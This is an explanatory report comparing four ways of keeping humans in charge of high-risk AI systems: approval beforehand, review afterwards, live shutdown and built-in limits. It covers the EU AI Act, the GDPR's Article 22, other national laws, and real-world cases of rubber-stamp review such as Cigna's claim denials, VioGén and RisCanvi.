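# Human oversight of high-risk AI: approval beforehand, review afterwards, live shutdown and built-in limits compared

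## What are the four ways of keeping a human in charge of an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the arrangements by which people approve, correct, stop or limit what an AI system does. Lawmakers call for it mainly where a wrong output can deprive someone of an income, a job or their life. There are four ways to do it, and they fail in different ways: a person can check every output before it takes effect, review disputed outputs afterwards, watch the system as it runs and shut it down if necessary, or set its limits in advance and let it run unattended.

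The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* lists all four. The Commission, the European Union's executive body, published it on 19 February 2020 as a set of policy options for public comment, and excluded military uses. Human oversight was one of six kinds of requirement it considered, along with rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and remote biometric identification.

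In pre-validation, an output has no effect until a person has reviewed and approved it. The Commission's example was the refusal of an application for social security benefits, which it suggested only a human might decide. In post-hoc review, the output takes effect at once, but a person can review and change it later. The Commission would let an AI system process the refusal of a credit card on these terms. Live monitoring with deactivation lets a person watch a running system and intervene or switch it off. The Commission's example was a driverless car with a stop button, or an equivalent procedure, for when a human judges that the car is not operating safely. Design-time constraints are limits that people set before the system runs. In the Commission's example, a driverless car would have to keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front and stop operating in low visibility, when its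 sensors may become less reliable.

The Commission called this list non-exhaustive and did not rank the four. It said the type and degree of oversight should depend on the system's intended use and its possible effects on citizens and companies. The forms can be combined, since one car can have both a stop button and a rule about fog. The Commission did not explain why a human must approve the refusal of a benefit beforehand but not the refusal of a credit card. A plausible reason is that a benefit may be a claimant's only source of money, which is rarely true of a credit card.

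### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The proposed requirements covered only "high-risk" uses of AI, for which the European Commission offered a two-part test. First, the sector had to be one where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, including social security. Second, the particular use had to be risky. Hospital appointment scheduling would pass the first part but normally fail the second. Recruitment and remote biometric identification were to count as high-risk in any sector.

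The AI Act, the EU law that followed in 2024, kept the term but changed the test. Broadly, a high-risk AI system is one that the law subjects to extra duties because its use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The category covers AI in products already subject to safety law and AI for uses listed in an annex. Credit assessment is on that list, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so a system like the one in the Commission's credit-card example may well be high-risk today. The extra duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the annex and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

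The Act divides the duties between two main parties, providers and deployers, whose legal definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a claims-processing system is a provider, the benefits agency that runs it is a deployer, and the claimant is neither. An agency that builds its own system is both provider and deployer. The overseer, meaning the person who approves, reviews, monitors or stops the system, will usually work for the deployer. The provider decides whether the system has a stop button, and the deployer decides whether someone is there to use it.

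### Gates and switches

Researchers have long sorted human oversight by whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop", but the terms are ambiguous. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that people use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They instead propose a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision that takes effect if the person were removed.

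If the system's output cannot take effect without a person's action, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it can, but the person is able to prevent, modify or override the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. The test is what happens by default, when nobody outside the process intervenes. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become. Someone who watches an output and lets it pass is a switch, because the output would have gone through anyway. Baum and Laux do not regard that watching as idle, since the person would have intervened if the output had been bad.

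Under pre-validation, the system cannot act until a human approves. The other three designs let it run by itself, and Baum and Laux classify the ways of correcting it by timing. A "synchronous" human intervenes in real time, which is live monitoring. An "anticipatory" human sets boundaries beforehand, which is close to design-time constraints, though it is disputed whether such limits count as oversight.

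Post-hoc review fits less neatly because it covers two different kinds of review. The "asynchronous" human in their scheme reads daily logs or audits the system weekly, then adjusts its future behaviour. The Commission's credit-card reviewer reconsiders one applicant's refusal. Both act after the output has taken effect, but only the credit-card reviewer gives an applicant a new decision, and an organisation can easily have one kind of review without the other.

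| Design | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-validation | Before each output takes effect | Nothing takes effect |
| Post-hoc review | After the output takes effect | The output stands |
| Live monitoring with deactivation | While the system runs | The system keeps running |
| Design-time constraints | Before the system runs | The system acts within whatever limits it has |

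A gate guarantees that a human took part, but not that they did so well. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it still satisfies the definition. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight", as used in Article 14 of the AI Act, for people in the corrective position who have the preparation and the means to intervene. On that reading, the clerk is part of the process and counts as an overseer only if they also stand back from it. The Commission's list was broader and had pre-validation as its first item. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also reflects a practical concern that a person whose job is to keep files moving is badly placed to question whether they should be moving at all. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent person who looks at patterns across many decisions.

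One person can also hold several of these positions at once. In another of their examples, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or object, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand, if the car allows it.

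### From approval to veto

Engineers had been grading the division of work between people and computers long before the Commission made its list. The usual scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens turned the idea into a general framework for deciding what to automate and how far. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

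*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for people who work in aviation, gives a nine-level version. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer recommends one way to do the task. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation "when and if the human approves", and at level 6 it allows "a restricted time for human veto" before acting. At level 9 it acts and ignores the human.

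Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the human's role in kind, although it looks like any other step in the list. They liken an approval requirement to a gate and a veto window to a switch. If the overseer leaves the room, the computer waits at level 5 but acts at level 6 once the time runs out. An error therefore needs a human's approval to get through at level 5, whereas at level 6 it gets through unless a human stops it.

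The difference is clearer at high volume. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and its overseer can properly examine 200. With an approval rule, 800 outputs are waiting at the end of the first day and 1,600 at the end of the second. Somebody will notice the backlog and hire more staff, slow the system down or perhaps start approving outputs unread. With a veto rule, 800 outputs take effect unexamined every day without creating a backlog that anyone would notice.

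Sheridan argues that whether operators should stay in the loop is "not a binary choice", and that the useful question is which level to pick. That seems fair for everyday design. A veto works much like approval if the overseer is attentive, has few cases and has plenty of time to object, while approval is hardly a check if someone presses the button every three seconds. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the scale. The scale measures how much authority the machine has, and the causal test identifies what happens when the human does not respond.

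The same step appears in the debate over autonomous weapons, where the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have an especially long history. Sharkey (2018) adapts the engineering scale to five levels in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*. At the third level, the program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. At the fourth, the human "has restricted time to veto", so an operator who is distracted during that time in effect allows the attack.

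### One benefit claim under each design

In a hypothetical case, a tenant applies for housing support, and the agency's AI system checks the application against payroll records. The records contain a mix-up between the tenant and someone with the same name, so the tenant's income looks too high and the system outputs a refusal.

Under pre-validation, the refusal goes into a caseworker's queue, and so far the tenant has lost only time. A caseworker who opens the payroll record may notice two full-time jobs in two distant cities and override the output, but one who trusts the system may sign the wrong refusal and send it out under a human name. This design's persistent weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Commission's example reserved only the rejection for a human, so an agency could save money by letting the system grant claims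 by itself and holding back only the refusals. Mistaken grants would then go through unchecked.

With post-hoc review, the letter goes out the same day. The decision is solely automated, made without meaningful human involvement, until somebody looks at it. To get a review, the tenant has to understand the letter, object and wait, unless an auditor happens to pick that file. The reviewer may be as careful as the caseworker in the first version and may correct everything, including the arrears, but the tenant has had to live with the error in the meantime. A tenant who never objects may never get a review.

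Live monitoring would probably miss this claim because the overseer sees a dashboard of totals, which one wrong refusal among thousands barely changes. If a faulty data feed has mixed up hundreds of tenants, though, the refusal rate jumps and the overseer can halt the system. The reaction window is the time between the first sign of a fault and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. Here it runs from the jump in refusals until the first rents fall due. The agency also needs a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. It has one if human staff take over the claims and existing payments continue. Stopping the system would itself cause harm if it also froze everyone's payments.

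Under design-time constraints, the agency made the important decision months earlier, when it ruled that the system may never issue a refusal on conflicting payroll data. The tenant's file goes straight to a caseworker, and no one has to be watching at the time. This works only if somebody foresaw the problem, since a rule that covered only *missing* records would allow this refusal.

### Speed, accountability, practicality

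The designs can be compared on three measures. The first is speed, which includes both how long a design delays a correct output and how soon it catches a wrong one. Pre-validation does badly on delay because sound decisions have to wait for approval along with unsound ones. For live monitoring, the time taken to catch an error matters most. Sheridan describes an air traffic controller who is called back to the screen by an alert and must drop another task, grasp the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft. Even when people can switch off the automation and take manual control, they need time to work out what has gone wrong, in some cases much longer than the designers expect.

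Accountability means that someone can establish afterwards who decided, on what information, and who must answer for it. Records help, and the European Commission wanted providers to document how they built and trained their systems so that others could trace and verify problematic decisions. But records are not always enough. Sheridan observes that when hardware fails, the fault is usually detectable and there is someone to blame. More often, the software has met a situation its designers did not quite plan for, and the humans have slightly misunderstood what it was doing. Sheridan recommended a clear policy, set in advance, on who has authority and who has responsibility.

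Practicality is whether the deployer can run the design day to day with the staff, skills and money it has. Switches look cheaper than gates because one person can cover many outputs. Baum and Laux, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, warn that this saving may be deceptive. The person on the loop has to stay vigilant without the engagement of taking part, which can make the job harder.

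The weight each yardstick deserves depends on whether the harm is reversible, meaning a later correction can put the person back where they would have been. Post-hoc review relies on reversibility more than the other designs do, because it lets the output take effect before anyone checks it. The harm from a credit card arriving three weeks late is mostly reversible, but the harm from a collision is not. The housing claim falls in between, since the agency can pay the arrears but cannot give back a flat that the tenant lost while waiting.

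When the Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must weigh how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Under Article 7, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This criterion decides what belongs on the list and does not prescribe a form of oversight. Still, if the tenant's health suffered after a wrongful refusal, prompt back-payment would not make the refusal "easily reversible".

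## Which of the four does the law require?

For most high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act lets providers and deployers choose among the four designs. It requires providers to build systems that people can oversee and deployers to assign capable people to oversee them. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Firmer rules come from laws about particular decisions, chiefly EU data protection law and a few newer measures in Europe, Asia and North America.

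### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its wording as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Built-in limits are therefore probably not enough on their own, because a system that ran within well-chosen limits but gave nobody a way to observe or interrupt it would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

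The Act's preamble does give built-in limits a place. Under Recital 73, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has operational limits it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. A preamble guides interpretation and creates no duties of its own, but this one suggests that lawmakers saw built-in limits as a supplement to a human overseer, not a replacement.

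Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore a backstop, and a provider misuses it by leaving known errors in a system for a caseworker to catch. The aim also covers risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a benefits agency buying a tool meant for sorting claims and letting it decide them.

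Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the housing example, the provider could program the system to hold every refusal until a caseworker enters a reason. It could instead write in the instructions that a caseworker must check each refusal. The instruction costs the provider less, but it works only if the agency has enough caseworkers.

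Paragraph 4 sets out what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

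The provider must enable all five "as appropriate and proportionate", which allows the argument that a given system needs less of one than of another.

These abilities span the four designs. A caseworker who sees a refusal before it goes out must be able to disregard it, a reviewer must be able to reverse it a month later, and someone watching a dashboard must be able to stop the system. Paragraph 4 does not oblige anyone to examine a particular output. On a literal reading, the housing agency could send a thousand automatic letters a day and comply with Article 14, as long as a competent person could follow what the system was doing, reverse a letter and halt the run. The Commission's 2020 White Paper had suggested allowing only a human to refuse a social security benefit, but Article 14 contains no such rule. A regulator could still answer that proportionate oversight means prior approval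 when a refusal can leave someone without a home, and the wording supports that argument as well as the literal reading.

A provider can supply warnings and training about automation bias, but Article 14 sets no test of whether overseers then catch more errors. It also does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one, so a stop button that works more slowly than the reaction window is not clearly unlawful. In a benefits system, the provider controls whether the software halts cleanly, but only the agency can arrange for payments to continue afterwards.

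### Two people must confirm a match

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act or decide on the basis of a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is pre-validation by two people, and it is the only place where Article 14 prescribes a design.

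Recital 73 makes the two-person rule less demanding than it sounds. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Such a log shows that two people confirmed the match, but not that they judged it independently, and the second check adds little if one person simply repeats the other's view.

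The two-person rule has a wide exemption. It does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption requires such a law, but a member state can pass one itself. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police without a second verifier must still request authorisation to run recorded material through such a system in search of a suspect or convicted person. They must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. If the request is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked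 to that use. They also may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output. So at least one person must assess a match before it leads to an arrest, and the authorisation is a separate check on the search itself.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 also sets out deployers' general duties. They must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They can decide how to organise their own staff and resources for this. They must keep any automatic system logs that they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act's annex makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers before introducing a high-risk system at work.

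Authority is probably the hardest of these to secure. A caseworker whose manager queries every override may have the training and job title but little practical power to disagree with the system. Article 26 gives no measure of authority, such as a minimum time per case or protection from reprisals.

The monitoring duty comes closest to requiring live monitoring with deactivation. Deployers must monitor the system following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This obliges deployers to use the means of stopping a system that Article 14 gives the overseer.

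That monitoring duty is still less strict than a requirement to have someone watch a screen. Article 26 sets no frequency, so a weekly check of the logs might be enough, depending on the instructions. The trigger is also a risk from the system, and one mistaken refusal may not reveal such a risk. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

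### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's annex, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers' reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment has been in force since late July.

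A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one such standard, on quality management. The rest, including a draft on human oversight, were still in development. Providers now designing oversight have little official detail beyond the wording of Article 14.

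The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and run it for years without Article 14 ever applying, provided nobody significantly redesigns it. Older systems intended for public authorities, which would include the housing agency's, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For machinery, the amendment requires the Commission to add requirements to machinery law that reflect the Act's own, including those on oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

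### A human reviewer does not lower the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules by arguing that its system only advises a person who takes the final decision. The classification of a system in the annex depends on its intended purpose, which adding a human does not change. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be the reason a system is not high-risk.

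Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications for a human resources department. The tool remains high-risk even though a manager signs off the final hire, because the ranking has already shaped which candidates the manager considers.

The AI Act exempts some systems on the annex's list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, prepare material for an assessment or improve work that a human has already completed. Human involvement can matter indirectly here, since the way people use a system may help a provider show that its task is that limited. A provider has a better case for exempting a tool that removes duplicate applications before a recruiter reads them than one that scores the applicants. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and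 a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by adding a reviewer. Splitting the work among several AI components does not help either, since the draft treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in the general part of the draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a round-up dated 24 November, covers a consultation on another high-risk template but mentions no final guidelines, so the May draft appears to be the latest version.

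### The GDPR makes human involvement a condition or a safeguard

In data protection law, by contrast, human involvement changes which rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It applies whether or not the software counts as AI. If a caseworker really decides the tenant's claim, the agency's system is still high-risk, but the refusal falls outside Article 22.

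Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, distinguish two roles for the human in this article. Under paragraph 1, human involvement is a condition of the decision, since a person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated one. Paragraph 2 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, human involvement is a safeguard available on request, since the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

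The condition corresponds roughly to approval beforehand and the safeguard to review afterwards. For decisions authorised by law, though, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" and does not list them. A public benefits agency would probably rely on such a law, so the tenant's access to a human reviewer may depend on what the national legislature wrote. Solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

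Lawyers have disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a ban or a right that people must exercise. A ban would require the organisation to involve a human or find an exception before it decides, whereas a right to object would let the automated decision stand until someone complains. Lazcoz and de Hert report that Europe's data protection authorities and two Dutch courts read it as a ban, while a minority of scholars disagreed. The EU Court of Justice also read it as a ban in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

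A token reviewer does not satisfy the condition. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), draws on European guidelines from 2018. Under those guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies automatic results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. The AEPD lists questions for checking the reviewer's powers, training, independence and diligence, and means.

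The means a reviewer needs include time. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which it calculates would require reading and analysing 21 pages a minute. It also notes that some decisions, such as whether a passenger may board a flight, take effect too quickly for anyone to step in. A lack of independence can be harder to notice, for example when an organisation has invested heavily in a system and discourages staff from questioning it. These tests are a more practical guide to "authority" and "support" than Article 26 of the AI Act, but they come from a regulator's advice on a different law.

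Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR gives people no right to information about, or access to, the human who kept a decision from being solely automated. A tenant who receives a signed refusal cannot easily find out whether the caseworker spent twenty minutes on the file or three seconds. Lazcoz and de Hert would rather make organisations justify and document human involvement, using the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky processing. That seems a better use of regulators' time than waiting for individual complaints, since Article 22's 1995 predecessor was rarely enforced.

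There has been some enforcement of the safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the €2.6 million fine that the Italian authority imposed on Foodinho, a food delivery platform, in June 2021. Among other violations, Foodinho had automated decisions about its riders on the ground that this was necessary for their contracts, without taking the measures Article 22 requires.

### SCHUFA and the decisive score

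SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant a loan. The lender could point to an employee who handled the application. If both arguments held, an automated score could determine the outcome while Article 22 applied to nobody.

The EU Court of Justice closed that gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. According to the AEPD's summary, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party receives it and gives it decisive weight in a decision about the person. The credit agency then needs one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 and must provide the accompanying safeguards. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law supplied a valid exception.

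For pre-validation, this means that an organisation cannot rely on simply having a human somewhere in the process. If a bank employee approves or refuses loans by reading off a score, the credit agency has already made the decision in the legal sense. If the employee also weighs payslips and an explanation for a missed payment, the score may no longer be decisive. Whether it is decisive is a question of fact, and a bank that almost never departs from the score will struggle to show that its staff make the decisions.

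### Laws that start from the decision

Unlike the AI Act, Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, assigns a design to each level of impact. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire that places a system on one of four levels, based on its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and how lasting and reversible those effects are. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision, so recourse afterwards supplements prior human judgment. The scheme depends on honest scoring, because rating a system at level II instead of level III removes the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

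The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. On paper, this is stricter than requiring a human to approve a machine's proposal. Workers can also ask for a review of those decisions and other significant ones that a system takes or supports, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it and must be protected from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act does not include that protection. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the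 directive into national law.

Britain has moved towards review afterwards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions, such as refusing an ordinary loan, solely by automated means without needing one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The older restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Which rules apply still depends on whether human involvement was meaningful.

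South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan assessment, must have people manage and supervise it. They also have duties on risk management, explanation and record-keeping. The Act itself does not specify whether the supervisor must approve each output, review complaints or watch the system run. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

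Colorado's 2024 AI law provided for review after consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. After an adverse decision, the company using the system had to let the person correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The company did not have to offer an appeal if doing so was not in the person's interest, for example because delay might endanger their life. In August 2025 the state legislature, unable to agree on a rewrite, postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore a useful example of a design, but it may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do now.

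| Law | Decision | Design |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Most high-risk uses | None fixed; overseers must be able to monitor, override and stop |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Pre-validation by two people, with a carve-out for policing, migration, borders and asylum |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Continuing to use a high-risk system | Monitoring, with a duty to suspend use if it may present a risk |
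| GDPR, Article 22(1) | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful human involvement before the decision, close to pre-validation |
| GDPR, Article 22(2) and (3) | The same decisions, if a contract or consent permits automation | Post-hoc review on request |
| Canada's directive, levels I and II | Federal decisions with limited, reversible effects | Automation allowed, with recourse afterwards |
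| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Federal decisions with serious, lasting effects | Final decision by a human |
| Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or terminating a worker's account | Decision by a human, plus post-hoc review on request |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Most significant decisions without sensitive data | Post-hoc review on request |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact uses | Human supervision, no design fixed |
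| Colorado's AI law, 2024 text | Adverse consequential decisions | Post-hoc review on appeal, if technically feasible |

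## What happens when no output takes effect until a person approves it?

In the deployed systems with published figures, overseers approve nearly all the outputs they receive, sometimes within seconds. Prior approval can still prevent harm, because the overseer can stop a wrong output before it hurts anyone. How much harm it prevents depends largely on what the overseer can see and how hard it is for them to disagree.

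### From output to signature

The workflow is much the same in most settings. The system processes a file and produces an output, such as a score, a ranking or a proposed refusal, and the case joins a queue. An overseer opens the case, looks at the output and some of the evidence, and approves the output, changes it or returns the case for more information. The decision takes effect only after the system has logged the result, ideally with the overseer's name, the time and a reason.

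By the time a person is asked to approve an output, the software has usually made many smaller choices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system that extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores how well they match the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then reviews the shortlist and makes the final decision. If the software misreads a qualification at the first step, the applicant may never reach the shortlist, and the recruiter will not know there was anything to correct.

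*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a simpler system that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". The software answered eight of 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor answered the rest after an interview. The profile determined what help the person could get, and the person could not appeal it. About a third of the unemployed were put in the lowest profile, which excluded them from most support.

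Counsellors could accept the software's profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type in a justification, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change.

### What the design promises and what it costs

Pre-validation is meant to prevent any output from harming someone before a person has looked at it, but the wait can also cause harm. A tenant can lose a flat while a correct approval waits for review, and a woman who reports a violent partner may need protection that night.

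Requiring approval is also meant to provide a named decision-maker, but having one can make a decision harder to challenge. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker, so an inmate would find it very difficult to appeal the tool's output, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

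The obvious drawbacks of requiring approval are the staff it takes and the delay, which grows well before cases arrive faster than they can be reviewed. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one overseer handles them. The average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) days, where μ is the number of cases the overseer can review in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If the overseer can review 20 cases a day and 16 arrive, a case takes a quarter of a day on average. If 19 arrive, it takes a full day, and if 20 or more arrive, the queue keeps growing.

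Maintaining the software also takes staff. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers judge how likely a suspect was to reoffend. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported that the force stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and comply with ethical and legal oversight.

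### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna saved doctors' time by making each approval review extremely short. Its system, PXDX, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that illness. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that doctors signed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

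Former Cigna doctors said that they signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One called the work "click and submit" and said that 50 cases took ten seconds. A single doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

PXDX was a matching list rather than a learning system, but the economics would be similar with AI. According to former executives, an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That saving is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a proper review would have cost.

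Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients were still harmed financially if they were billed for care that their insurance should have covered. If the former employees' account is right, a doctor signed every denial, so PXDX met the formal definition of pre-validation, but it provided none of the protection that pre-validation is meant to give.

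### Police, prisons and job centres

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, explains the version then in use. An officer marked each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software added up the weighted answers and assigned one of five risk levels, which officers could raise but not lower. The level determined how much police protection the woman got.

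Officers rarely changed the risk level that VioGén assigned. Eticas cites a 2014 study in which they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, in a report that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The Times also examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk.

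These are the cases in which an officer's override might have mattered, but we can't tell from them how many low scores were unreasonable at the time. In November 2024 about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were in the lower-risk group, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The share among the killings was 56%, so the scores probably carried some information, although the two figures cover different periods. The updated system announced in January 2025 can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk. This built-in limit removes the most dangerous output instead of relying on an officer to catch it.

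About 100 of the 750 daily users of RisCanvi, a risk-assessment tool used in Catalonia's prisons, are "validators" who check whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the tool's result "in 95% of cases, if not more". Government sources told the newspaper Ara that the tool's success rate was 75–80%, so validators seem to agree with it more often than it is right.

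That gap is not strong evidence of carelessness, because a validator cannot check whether someone will reoffend next year and may have no better information than the tool. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, found it about as accurate as human experts and generally more lenient. More overrides might therefore keep more people in prison without improving accuracy.

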